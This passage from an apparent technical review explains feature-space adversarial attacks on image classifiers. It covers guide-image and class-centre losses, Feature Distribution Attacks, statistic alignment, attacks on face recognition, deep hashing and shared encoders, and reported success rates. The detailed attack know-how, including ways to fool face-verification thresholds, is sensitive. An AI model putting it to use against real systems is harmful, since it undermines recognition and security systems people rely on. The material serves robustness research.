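The attacks described so far compute their loss at the end of the network, on the logits or on the features just before them. An attacker can also choose an earlier layer and push the picture's features there towards those of another class. If the features are close enough, the later layers receive nearly the same input as they would from a real picture of that class, so they produce its label, even though the loss may not include the label.

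### Matching one guide image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start from an original picture $x$ and a guide image $x_g$ of another class, and solve

$$\min_{x'}\ \|\phi_l(x')-\phi_l(x_g)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty<\epsilon$$

where $\phi_l(x)$ is the list of features of $x$ at layer $l$. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as an altered form of Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack. The new loss replaces cross-entropy, and a hard limit on each pixel value replaces the distance penalty. A budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale was enough for most pictures.

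Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. Sabour and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of pictures and altered one picture in each pair to match the other, the guide, on the 4,096 features just before the logits (layer FC7). CaffeNet assigned the altered picture to the guide's class in 95% of cases and never to its original class. Attacks on several other networks produced the guide's class in 97–100% of cases. These were white-box results. The examples transferred poorly to other networks, which misclassified 54% of them on average but usually did not choose the guide's class.

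The feature attack imitated more than the guide's label. At a budget of 10, it reduced the distance to the guide's FC7 features to about 12% of its starting value. In 71% of pairs, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training pictures. An attack on the label alone produced features that lay apart from those of natural pictures. It also preserved more of the original picture's activation pattern. Of the FC7 activations that were non-zero for either the original or the altered picture, 39% were non-zero for both after the label attack, compared with 12% after the feature attack.

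This closeness does not depend on anything the network has learned. When Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random orthogonal weights, the distance at FC7 again fell to 12%. Closeness in feature space is therefore partly a product of the architecture, and on its own is weak evidence that an attack has imitated a class. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation does not account for the closeness either. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the original picture, the distance never fell below 80%.

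On some small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method needed perturbations so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed to match FC7 features in a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, although it could still match that network's logits. Sabour and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning had distorted the features, so that Euclidean distance between them no longer meant much.

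### LOTS and face recognition

L-BFGS is slow, and Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, replaced it with plain gradient steps. The name stands for "layerwise origin-target synthesis". The loss is half the squared distance to a target list of features $\tau$, which can come from one picture or from anywhere else:

$$L=\tfrac12\|\tau-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

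1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute value, so that one pixel value moves by 1 out of 255 and the others move by no more than that.
3. Subtract the result from the picture and clip any value outside the legal range.
4. Round a copy to whole pixel values and stop if the copy fools the system. Otherwise continue from the unrounded picture.

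This update keeps the relative sizes of the gradients, which a sign step discards. It has no fixed perturbation budget. The attack runs until it succeeds or reaches 500 rounds. Beyond that, the changes tend to be plainly visible.

Rozsa and colleagues tested the feature loss on VGG Face, a public research network that recognises 2,622 people. Their target was the mean of the features from up to 50 photographs of a person, which is a class centre. They took twelve starting photographs and aimed each at every other person in the data set. The feature loss reached the chosen person in about 98.3% of attempts, compared with about 98.4% for a loss on the softmax output. The feature loss made less visible changes to ten of the twelve photographs, as measured by structural similarity. Most failures involved the same few dozen targets, whichever photograph the attack started from.

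They also tested systems that drop the classifier and accept a face when its features lie close enough to the mean of a person's features. They set the threshold so that one impostor in 1,000 would pass without an attack. Against these systems, the attack reached every target, as expected, because the loss directly reduces the distance that they check.

### The Activation Attack

Feature matching later helped to break some defences that had withstood gradient-sign attacks, but most work on it has concerned transfer between models. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Activation Attack to improve transfer. The attack changes the original image to reduce the Euclidean distance between its features and those of a guide image at a single layer of the source model, using the momentum and sign steps of Dong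 and colleagues. The attacker keeps a gallery of images from each class and chooses as the guide the target-class image whose features are furthest from the original's.

Inkawhich and colleagues reported that the attack beat competition-winning methods by more than 30% in targeted measures. The advantage did not hold when Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested the attack on all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*. On 5,000 pictures with random targets, it did worse than the momentum method with cross-entropy for all twelve pairs of source and victim models. With ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the victim, for example, its targeted success rate was 1.96%, against 3.96% for the momentum method. With VGG-19 as the source and Inception v3 as the victim, its rate was 0.08%, about what chance would give.

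### The Feature Distribution Attack

A guide image has features specific to that picture as well as features typical of its class. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid copying the picture-specific features by training a classifier to recognise the features of a class.

One attack trains a separate classifier for each class $c$ and layer $l$, using the ImageNet training pictures. Each classifier is a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. It takes the features $\phi_l(x)$ from the source model and returns the probability $p(c\mid\phi_l(x))$ that they come from a picture of class $c$. To make an adversarial example, the attacker cuts the source model off at layer $l$, attaches the classifier for the target class and follows the gradient back through both to the pixels.

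The attack has three variants, each of which maximises a different quantity:

- FDA uses only the target's probability, $p(t\mid\phi_l(x'))$.
- FDA+ms also lowers the probability of the true class $y$, by maximising $\lambda\,p(t\mid\phi_l(x'))-(1-\lambda)\,p(y\mid\phi_l(x'))$ with $\lambda=0.8$.
- FDA+fd also pushes the features away from where they started, by maximising $p(t\mid\phi_l(x'))+\eta\,\dfrac{\|\phi_l(x')-\phi_l(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_l(x)\|_2}$ with $\eta=10^{-6}$.

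All three take ten sign steps with momentum, each a tenth of the budget of 16/255. Inkawhich and colleagues compared them with two cross-entropy attacks that also took ten steps. These are the targeted success rates on ImageNet with random targets among all 1,000 classes:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
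| Projected gradient descent | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Momentum method | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| FDA | 15.5% | 18.1% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| FDA+ms | 21.7% | 23.4% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| FDA+fd | 29.0% | 30.9% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

This was a very large gain at the time, but it looks much smaller next to Zhao and colleagues' later results. In those, cross-entropy with smoothed gradients and random resizing slightly beat FDA+fd's success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 20 steps and far exceeded it after 300. The feature loss made good progress in ten steps, but the table does not show that it would still lead if every attack ran until it stopped improving.

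The effect of the extra term in FDA+fd is surprising, since its weight is only one millionth. A likely explanation is that the classifier's gradient nearly vanishes once its output is almost exactly one, so even a tiny second term can set the direction of a sign step. The paper does not test this explanation. If it is right, the extra term would start to matter only after the features already looked like the target's.

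Most of the attack's computation goes into training the classifiers, and each adversarial example then takes little computation to make. Covering ten classes at 14 layers of DenseNet-121 took 140 classifiers, and covering all 1,000 classes at one layer took 1,000. The classifiers can also be large. At the best layer of DenseNet-121, the features form 1,024 channels on a 14 by 14 grid. A classifier that reads all of these values needs about 40 million weights for its first hidden layer, roughly five times as many as DenseNet-121 has in total.

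### Several layers at once

The same group then extended the attack to several layers. As Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) write it in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, a paper on models that share no labels, the attack maximises an average over a set of layers $\mathcal L$:

$$\frac1{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal L}\left[p(t\mid\phi_l(x'))+\eta\,\frac{\|\phi_l(x')-\phi_l(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_l(x)\|_2}\right]$$

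Another version adds the source model's cross-entropy loss for the target class, so the attack moves both the output and the inner layers' features toward that class. Inkawhich and colleagues report that some of the highest targeted success rates in the multi-layer work are about 50%, for ImageNet networks that share all their labels.

The attacker chooses the layers with a greedy search that adds one at a time. They can run the search without querying the victim model, by making adversarial examples on one of their own networks and testing them on another. For ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the search typically selected four or five layers, so each target class needs four or five classifiers per source model.

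### Statistic alignment

Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid both using the classifiers and copying a single picture too literally. They objected that the Activation Attack uses Euclidean distance, which compares features position by position. If the original shows a cat on the left and the guide shows a dog on the right, the attack has to create the dog's features and also move them across the picture. The rule for choosing a guide adds to the problem because it favours distant images, and a dog on the opposite side has a larger Euclidean distance from the original than one in the same place.

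They therefore treat the features at a layer as a collection of $M$ vectors, one for each position in the picture, and compare the two collections without regard to position. Write $s_i$ for the vectors of the altered picture and $r_j$ for those of the guide. The Pair-wise Alignment Attack minimises a statistic known as the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\frac1{M^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,s_j)+\frac1{M^2}\sum_{i,j}k(r_i,r_j)-\frac2{M^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,r_j)$$

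The kernel $k$ measures how similar two vectors are. These sums compare every vector with every other, so shuffling the positions does not change the result.

What the attack matches depends on the kernel. With $k(s,r)=s^\top r$, the expression reduces to the squared distance between the two mean vectors. With $k(s,r)=(s^\top r)^2$, it becomes

$$\Big\|\frac1M\sum_i s_is_i^\top-\frac1M\sum_j r_jr_j^\top\Big\|_F^2$$

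where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. This version matches how strongly each pair of channels responds together, averaged over the picture. It did best in the experiments, ahead of both the linear kernel and a Gaussian one. Adding a constant inside the square, which gives the means some weight again, only lowered the success rate.

The Global-wise Alignment Attack is simpler than the pair-wise version. It matches the mean and variance of each channel and leaves out the relations between channels, so it does not have to compare every pair of positions. On a 14 by 14 grid, each sum in the pair-wise version has 38,416 terms.

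Programs that repaint a photograph in the style of a painting match similar statistics. Some adversarial attacks use this idea more directly. They alter the style statistics of an image's features, then use a decoder to turn the altered features back into an image. These attacks are also called "feature-space", but they do not match a target's features under a limit on pixel changes.

Both alignment attacks used 20 momentum steps and a budget of 0.07, or about 18 on the 0–255 scale. On the 5,000 pictures with random targets, the squared kernel beat the momentum method on nine of the twelve pairs of source and victim and lost on the three with VGG-19 as the source. Its best result was 7.36%, from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, where it led the momentum method by 3.4 percentage points. The largest gain that Gao and colleagues report, 6.92 points, is for the same pair but is measured against a weak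 baseline that scored 0.44%.

The second measure helps to explain the low rates. Among the squared-kernel examples that reached the target class on ResNet-50, 14.88% also reached it on DenseNet-121. The success rate over all examples was 7.36%, so at most half of them can have reached the target on ResNet-50. The matching therefore often failed even on the source model, but the examples that succeeded there transferred at about twice the overall rate.

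Doing without trained classifiers seems to have greatly reduced the success rate. In transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the squared kernel succeeded 6.08% of the time with random targets, while FDA+fd reached 30.9% with half as many steps and a slightly smaller budget. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two papers used different images.

### Which layer to attack

According to *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), early layers are largely invertible, meaning that one can reconstruct something close to the original image from their features. Copying another picture's early features therefore comes close to copying its pixels, which would exceed the budget. Consistent with this, Sabour and colleagues found that at a budget of 10, the distance to the guide at CaffeNet's second convolutional layer fell only to 66% of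 its starting value, compared with 12% at FC7.

Even a close match to the target class at an early layer does little to help a targeted attack succeed. Inkawhich and colleagues used their classifiers to track the target class's probability through the layers of both the source and victim models. Adversarial examples made at the earliest layers resembled the target class there, but the resemblance faded in later layers. The victim often misclassified these examples, but seldom as the target class.

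Examples made at the last layers, by contrast, changed the last layers of the source model a great deal but those of the victim much less. The best examples came from layers in between and raised the target's probability throughout both networks. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018) had already proposed that intermediate layers work best because networks learn similar simple features but diverge as the features become more abstract. On this account, an attacker should choose the latest layer whose features different networks still share.

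A layer sweep tested the Feature Distribution Attack at different depths in three source models, using ten target classes. The best layer of DenseNet-121 gave an average targeted success rate of 34% on the other two networks, and the best layer of ResNet-50 gave 18%. Success varied with layer depth in much the same way whichever network was the victim, so an attacker could find a good layer using their own models. VGG-19 was a poor source at every depth, with a best average of 2.3%. Its classes also lay closer together in feature space, judging by the number of tiny attack steps needed to move an image's features from one class to another.

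Inkawhich and colleagues believe that the best layer marks the point where a network has formed its classes and begins processing specific to its architecture. They support this by comparing each layer's classifiers with the source model's final output. Agreement was low in the early layers and began to rise sharply just after the best layer.

Gao and colleagues' sweeps support this only in part. For ResNet-50 with random targets, the Feature Distribution Attack and statistic alignment both worked best at the same layer, the fifth of six blocks in the third of the network's four groups. For DenseNet-121, the Feature Distribution Attack worked best at the end of the third group, while statistic alignment kept improving with depth and did best near the end of the fourth. If one layer marked the boundary between shared and private features, both attacks should have worked best there. The best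 layer seems to depend on the loss as well as the network.

### The guide image and the target class

In a white-box attack, almost any image can serve as the guide. Sabour and colleagues paired 20 original pictures with more than 1,000 guides from all the ImageNet classes. Even with the perturbation budget halved to 5, the distance between the altered picture and its guide at layer FC7 stayed above 80% of its starting value in only 0.1% of pairs.

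The choice of guide, the picture whose features the attack imitates, matters more when the attack must transfer to another model. When Inkawhich and colleagues introduced the successor to their Activation Attack, they named the earlier attack's reliance on one carefully selected picture as a weakness. Gao and colleagues kept a gallery of 20 pictures per class and, as in the Activation Attack, chose the guide with the largest loss, but they measured that loss with their own statistic. Their comparison therefore changed both the choice of guide and the distance measure, so it doesn't separate their effects on the improvement. Later transfer attacks have also used other pictures in a different way, by mixing their features into the source model's layers during the attack.

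The choice of target class has a much clearer effect. Gao and colleagues ranked the classes for each picture by the network's confidence and aimed at a fixed rank. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the squared kernel had these targeted success rates:

| Rank of the target class | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 37.98% |
| 10th | 21.10% |
| 100th | 11.2% |
| 500th | 5.12% |
| 1,000th | 1.74% |

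With the second-ranked class as the target, even the Activation Attack reached 18.86% on this pair, ten times its rate with random targets. Nearby targets are still easier when an attack matches features, so a feature attack can look far stronger than it is if a paper reports results only for easy targets.

### When source and victim share no labels

Most transfer experiments use networks trained on the same classes and the same pictures. An output loss relies on the shared classes, because a source model that was never trained on the class "snake" has no snake logit to raise. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) removed the overlap to test whether feature attacks would still work.

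They combined ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "bird" or "big cat", then trained the source models on 15 and the victim models on the other 15. In one split, both sets included different kinds of dogs, cats and vehicles. In a harder split, the source models had all the dogs and the victim models had all the cats.

The attacker first chooses one of the source model's classes as a proxy for the target class. To find it, they run pictures of the source model's classes through the victim model and record the labels it gives. If the victim often labels lizards as snakes, "lizard" becomes the proxy for "snake". These queries are needed only once, before the attack begins. The attacker then alters the original picture to resemble the proxy class on the source model, hoping that the victim will label it as the target class.

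Inkawhich and colleagues did this with the momentum method on cross-entropy and with the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack without its cross-entropy term. Both took ten steps at a budget of 16/255 and used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 together as source models. The table gives targeted success rates for some of the pairs, averaged over six victims and roughly 3,300 pictures for each:

| Division | Target | Proxy | Output loss | Feature loss |
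|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Either of two dog classes | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Easier | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Easier | Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Easier | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Harder | Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Harder | Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| Harder | Clothing | Instrument | 8.5% | 8.2% |

The feature loss did better than the output loss on 20 of the 21 pairs tested. With 15 classes, random answers would hit the target about 6.7% of the time, and many of the output loss's rates are no higher. The output loss still steered the victim models a little. With small vehicles as the proxy for large ones, it caused errors on 26.3% of pictures, and about a quarter of those errors landed on the target. The feature loss caused errors on 75.8%, and 86% of those landed on the target.

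Choosing a proxy that the victim often confuses with the target does not guarantee success. Boats were among the strongest matches for large vehicles but hardly worked as a proxy. Success also depended on the original picture. With lizards as the proxy for snakes, attacks using the feature loss succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but 32% of clothing pictures.

A larger test used ImageNet networks as source models and networks trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 scene classes, as victims. Twelve of the 20 class pairs had related but different labels, such as "mountain tent" for "campsite". The feature loss averaged 26.4% on these pairs, and cross-entropy averaged 2.3%. On the eight pairs with a class in common, the feature loss averaged 43.7% and cross-entropy 3.1%. Cross-entropy did badly even when the source model had the right label, so missing labels cannot be the main reason for its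 low rates. The ten-step limit may partly explain them, since Zhao and colleagues showed how much output losses like it gain from longer runs.

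## How does an attack aim at the centre of a class?

An attacker with many pictures of the target class can average the pictures' features and aim at that average, as Rozsa and colleagues did in their attack on face recognition. This avoids copying the quirks of a single guide image.

### The class-centre loss

Let $h=\phi(x')$ be the features of the altered picture, usually those just before the logits, and let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be the features of $n$ pictures of the target class $t$. The class centre and the loss are

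$$\mu_t=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n r_j,\qquad L_{centre}=\tfrac12\|h-\mu_t\|^2$$

Expanding the square gives

$$L_{centre}=\tfrac12\|h\|^2-\mu_t\cdot h+\tfrac12\|\mu_t\|^2$$

The last term is constant, so minimising the loss raises $\mu_t\cdot h$. This is a weighted sum of the features with the centre as the weights, the same form as a logit. The first term penalises the size of $h$. Without it, the attack could lower the loss without limit by making the features larger.

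For squared distances, averaging the pictures first loses nothing, because

$$\frac1n\sum_j\|h-r_j\|^2=\|h-\mu_t\|^2+\frac1n\sum_j\|r_j-\mu_t\|^2$$

and the second term on the right does not depend on the altered picture. Moving towards the centre is the same as moving towards all $n$ pictures at once, on average. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, point out that the mean is the best single representative of a group under squared Euclidean distance and a wider family of related measures. Cosine distance is not in that family.

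### A classifier made of centres

Snell, Swersky and Zemel wanted a classifier that could learn a new class from a handful of pictures. Theirs averages the features of the labelled pictures in each class and turns the distances to these centres into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\|h-\mu_k\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|h-\mu_j\|^2}},\qquad -\|h-\mu_k\|^2=-\|h\|^2+2\mu_k\cdot h-\|\mu_k\|^2$$

The term $-\|h\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms form a linear layer with weights $2\mu_k$ and bias $-\|\mu_k\|^2$. An attacker who has the feature layers and some labelled pictures can therefore build a working last layer without training one. This can work even for classes the network has never seen. Snell and colleagues reached 68.2% accuracy on five new classes from a small version of ImageNet, using five pictures of each class, where guessing would give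 20%.

The centre loss differs from a loss on these logits because it also depends on the size of the features, through the term $\|h\|^2$, which has no effect on the classifier's decision.

### How the pull changes on the way

Gradient descent on the centre loss moves the features in the direction $\mu_t-h$. The logit loss, $-z_t$, moves them in the direction $w_t$, the weight vector of the target class. The gradient of the centre loss with respect to the features shrinks to zero as they approach the centre, whereas that of the logit loss is constant. For both losses, the chain rule converts this gradient into a gradient with respect to the pixels.

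A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so a sign attack does not slow down as the pull fades near the centre, and will probably overshoot and jitter around it. The direction of the pull matters more than its fading. A picture of class $y$ usually starts near its own centre, so the first pull is roughly $\mu_t-\mu_y$, towards the target and away from the true class. The logit loss has no part that pushes away from the true class.

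In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied the same direction in pixel space, where an attacker needs no model. They shifted inputs along the difference between the mean inputs of two classes. They proved that, under some conditions on the data, this fools accurate linear classifiers and can also fool more complex ones. However, they also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, so transfer is not guaranteed.

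A small example shows how the losses differ. Suppose there are only two features and three classes, with centres A at (2, 0), B at (0, 2) and C at (−2, 0), and the classifier picks the nearest centre. The attack starts at A's centre, aims at B's and can move the features freely:

| Features | Squared distance to A, B and C | Pull of the centre loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0, 8, 16 | (−2, 2) | A |
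| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 4.5, 12.5 | (−1.5, 1.5) | A |
| (1, 1) | 2, 2, 10 | (−1, 1) | A and B tie |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 4.5, 0.5, 8.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | B |
| (0, 2) | 8, 0, 8 | (0, 0) | B |

The label changes from A to B at (1, 1), halfway between the two centres, where the pull is half its original size. The features have then moved about 1.41 units, the shortest distance to the boundary between A and B. Reaching C's region would take 2 units, since the midpoint between A and C is (0, 0).

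The logit loss moves the features in the direction of B's weight vector, (0, 4). They move straight up from (2, 0) and cross the boundary at (2, 2), after 2 units instead of the 1.41 needed with the centre loss. With the centre loss, B's logit finishes at most 8 above A's. The logit loss reaches the same lead at (2, 4) and continues to increase it without a limit.

Cross-entropy on these logits behaves first like the centre loss and then like the logit loss. At first A is by far the strongest competing class, so the features move in almost exactly the same direction as under the centre loss. At B's centre, A and C are equally strong and their sideways pushes cancel, so the features move straight up, as with the logit loss.

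In this simple picture, the centre loss suits an attacker who wants to change the label while moving the features as little as possible, while the logit loss suits one who wants a large lead for the target class. In practice, however, the attacker can move the features only by changing pixels within the budget.

### Neural collapse

In some networks, the centre loss and the output losses aim at nearly the same place. Papyan, Han and Donoho found in 2020 that when training continues long after a network classifies every training picture correctly, four things tend to happen:

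1. The features of all training pictures in a class converge on the class centre.
2. The centres, measured from the mean of all features, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96.4 degrees.
3. The weight vectors of the last layer come to point in the same directions as these centres.
4. The network's label becomes the label of the nearest centre.

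This pattern is called neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network, $\mu_t-\mu_y$ is parallel to $w_t-w_y$, so the direction from the true class's centre to the target's is also the direction in which the target's logit gains fastest on the true class's logit.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested how attacks affect this arrangement. They trained two convolutional networks for 400 passes through the data, then attacked the CIFAR-10 training pictures with ten steps of projected gradient descent at a budget of 8/255. The attack used ordinary cross-entropy and no information about class centres. Random noise of a similar size barely disturbed the collapse, but the untargeted attack destroyed it, and the altered pictures no longer formed any clear pattern when grouped by true class.

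Grouping the attacked pictures' features by predicted class restored much of the pattern. The mean of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the original centre of that class. Because the untargeted attack had left the groups very unequal in size, Su and colleagues repeated the test with targeted attacks, using the next class in a circular order as each class's target. All of these attacks succeeded, and the features again jumped from near one class mean to near another. However, the new means had unequal lengths, and the features around them were more scattered than those of the unaltered pictures.

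So a cross-entropy attack on a collapsed network moves features roughly where a centre loss would have moved them. This is compatible with Sabour and colleagues' finding that attacks on the label alone leave features at a distance from those of natural pictures, because Su and colleagues measured the direction of group averages. A group's average can point towards the class centre even if the features of its members lie some distance from those of any natural picture.

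In adversarially trained networks, by contrast, attacks on the training pictures did not make their features move to another class's centre. Su and colleagues trained these networks until they classified every training picture correctly, with and without an attack. Collapse occurred for both the clean and the altered pictures, and the two sets of centres matched. The features of the altered pictures were more spread out, but they stayed around their own class's centre.

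That result does not extend to new pictures. Even in ordinary networks, collapse fails on test pictures, and Su and colleagues found that it fails more severely in adversarially trained ones. Robustness also does not depend on collapse, because TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on clean pictures against stability under attack, produces robust networks that showed no collapse even on their training data.

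The change of class also happens late in the network. Su and colleagues took adversarial examples for ordinary networks and assigned each one to the class with the nearest centre in an early layer. This gave the true class for about 40% of them. An attack on the output can therefore succeed while the early features are still closest to the centre of the original class.

### Attacking without the final layer

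Many classifiers consist of a public, pre-trained network with a new last layer for the task at hand. An attacker may have the public part but not the last layer, and so has no logits to attack. Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, replaced the missing logits with the distances $d_k=\|\phi(x')-\mu_k\|$ to the class centres and solved

$$\min_{x'}\ -\log\frac{e^{d_y}}{\sum_k e^{d_k}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

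The loss falls as the features move away from the centre of the true class $y$ relative to the other centres. (The equation in the paper has a maximum where the minimum should be, which would pull the picture back towards its own class, but the text describes minimisation.)

This loss pulls hardest towards the most distant class, which is odd for an untargeted attack. At A's centre in the two-dimensional example, the distances to B and C are 2.83 and 4, so C gets about 75% of the softmax weight and B only 23%, although B is easier to reach.

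Abdelkader and colleagues made the examples on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tried them on other networks trained on the same data. They compared the centre attack with transferred projected gradient descent, which had the source model's last layer. Both took 20 steps. The table gives the victim's remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Victim | Budget | Centre attack | Projected gradient descent |
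|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 4/255 | 53.0% | 55.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 8/255 | 26.4% | 29.9% |
| SENet-18 | 4/255 | 52.6% | 50.7% |
| SENet-18 | 8/255 | 23.7% | 22.4% |

Including two smaller budgets, the centre attack was stronger in nine of twelve comparisons, and the two attacks never differed by more than four percentage points. The result is less surprising given Snell and colleagues' argument. The attacker still needs labelled pictures to compute the centres, and distances to labelled centres already amount to a classifier.

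The centre attack in this experiment is untargeted. A targeted version follows if the attacker uses negative squared distances as logits and minimises cross-entropy for the target:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{-\|h-\mu_t\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|h-\mu_k\|^2}}$$

This is a cross-entropy attack on the linear layer with weights $2\mu_k$. Leaving out the denominator gives $\|h-\mu_t\|^2$, which is twice the class-centre loss. Abdelkader and colleagues tested neither version, so their results do not show how often either would make the classifier predict a chosen class.

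In a second experiment, Abdelkader and colleagues did build the victim from a pre-trained network. They froze the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network and trained only a new last layer, on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. The attacker knew nothing about the victim's classes and so could not compute their centres. Instead, the attack used the original ImageNet last layer and aimed at an ImageNet class that this layer ranked highly for the picture. After 80 steps at a budget of 8/255, the victim's error rate had risen from 22.1% to 66.2%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4%, about half as large an increase. Highly ranked targets again worked better than unlikely ones.

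### Anchor and prototype codes

Attacks on image retrieval test more cleanly whether a centre works better than a single guide. In deep hashing, a network turns each picture into a short code of +1s and −1s, and a search returns the pictures whose codes differ from the query's in the fewest positions. The number of differing positions is the Hamming distance. A targeted attack alters the query so that the search returns pictures of a chosen class.

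In *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) combined the codes of several pictures from the target class into an anchor code by taking the most common sign at each position. The anchor code is the binary counterpart of the mean, and they proved that it has the smallest possible total Hamming distance to the original codes. For example, the codes (+, +, −), (+, −, +) and (−, +, +) produce the anchor (+, +, +), which matches none of them. Its total distance to the three is 3, whereas the total for any one of the originals is 4.

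The attack then moves the query's code towards the anchor. With $K$ bits, anchor $h_a$ and network output $f(x')$ before rounding to +1 or −1, it minimises

$$-\frac1K\,h_a^\top\tanh\big(\alpha f(x')\big)$$

where $\alpha$ starts small so that the tanh function does not flatten the gradient too early. Bai and colleagues used projected gradient descent with 2,000 steps and a budget of 0.032, about 8/255.

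They compared an anchor from nine pictures with the code of one random picture and kept everything else the same. The measure is mean average precision with the target label counted as correct, which is high when pictures of the target class fill the top of the results. The last column gives the system's ordinary precision for unaltered queries and their true labels. These are the results on ImageNet:

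| Code length | One random picture | Anchor from nine pictures | Unaltered queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 44.4% | 63.7% | 51.0% |
| 32 bits | 58.3% | 77.8% | 62.7% |
| 48 bits | 62.5% | 82.3% | 67.8% |
| 64 bits | 65.6% | 82.1% | 70.1% |

The anchor improved the attack by 16 to 20 percentage points. With it, altered queries were also better at finding the target class than real pictures were at finding their own. This makes sense because a real picture can be untypical of its class, while an anchor code usually isn't. Three pictures were enough for the attack to beat the unaltered queries. According to Bai and colleagues, a single picture works badly when it is an outlier or lies close to the boundary with another class.

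The method still worked, though less well, for target classes that the network had not trained on. With nine pictures and 48 bits, precision for these classes was 55.1%.

An anchor code is computed from the target class alone, so it may lie close to the codes of other classes. In *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to produce a prototype code that is near the codes of relevant pictures and far from those of irrelevant ones. When they searched with the codes themselves at 32 bits, the prototype scored 71.9% and the anchor 64.4% on MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes with several labels per picture. On two other sets, the prototype's lead was about three or four points. Their full attack also beat Bai and colleagues' attack, but it generated the pictures differently and changed them two to three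 times as much, so the comparison of the codes is better evidence for the prototype.

A later paper has a formula for this kind of code. Wang, Lin and Li (2022), in *CgAT*, define a centre code which, in the simplest case, is

$$b^*=\mathrm{sign}\big(\bar b_{\text{same class}}-\bar b_{\text{other classes}}\big)$$

where each $\bar b$ is an average of codes. They use it to make untargeted examples, by pushing a picture's code away from its own centre code, and then to train the hashing network against those examples. For classes of equal size, the class mean minus the mean of the others points in the same direction as the class mean minus the overall mean. That is also the direction of a last-layer weight vector in a collapsed network.

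### Aiming at a shared encoder

An encoder is a network that produces features, and whoever downloads it chooses the final task. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, consider an attacker who has a public encoder but doesn't know which classifier someone will build on it. Without knowing the classes, the attacker has no class centres to aim at. The attack goes back to using a single guide, which the paper calls a "threat image" $x_g$.

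Instead of running a separate search for each picture, Lei and colleagues train a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for any input in one pass. With $E$ for the encoder, its loss is

$$2\,\|E(x')-E(x_g)\|_2+\|x'-x\|_2$$

The first term pulls the altered image's features towards those of the threat image, and the second keeps the altered image close to the original. If the features of the altered image and the threat image match exactly, every classifier built on the encoder must give the two images the same label.

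They tested ten encoders with the same architecture, all pre-trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. The table gives the average share of altered pictures that received the threat image's label, broken down by the dataset used to train the generator and the dataset in the victim's task. STL-10 and ANIMALS10 are other picture datasets with ten classes each.

| Generator trained on | CIFAR-10 task | STL-10 task | ANIMALS10 task |
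|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

The rates vary widely between encoders. The average of 60.8%, for example, covers a range from 21% to 98%. A single perturbation shared by all pictures did far worse than the generator, averaging 9% on the ANIMALS10 task.

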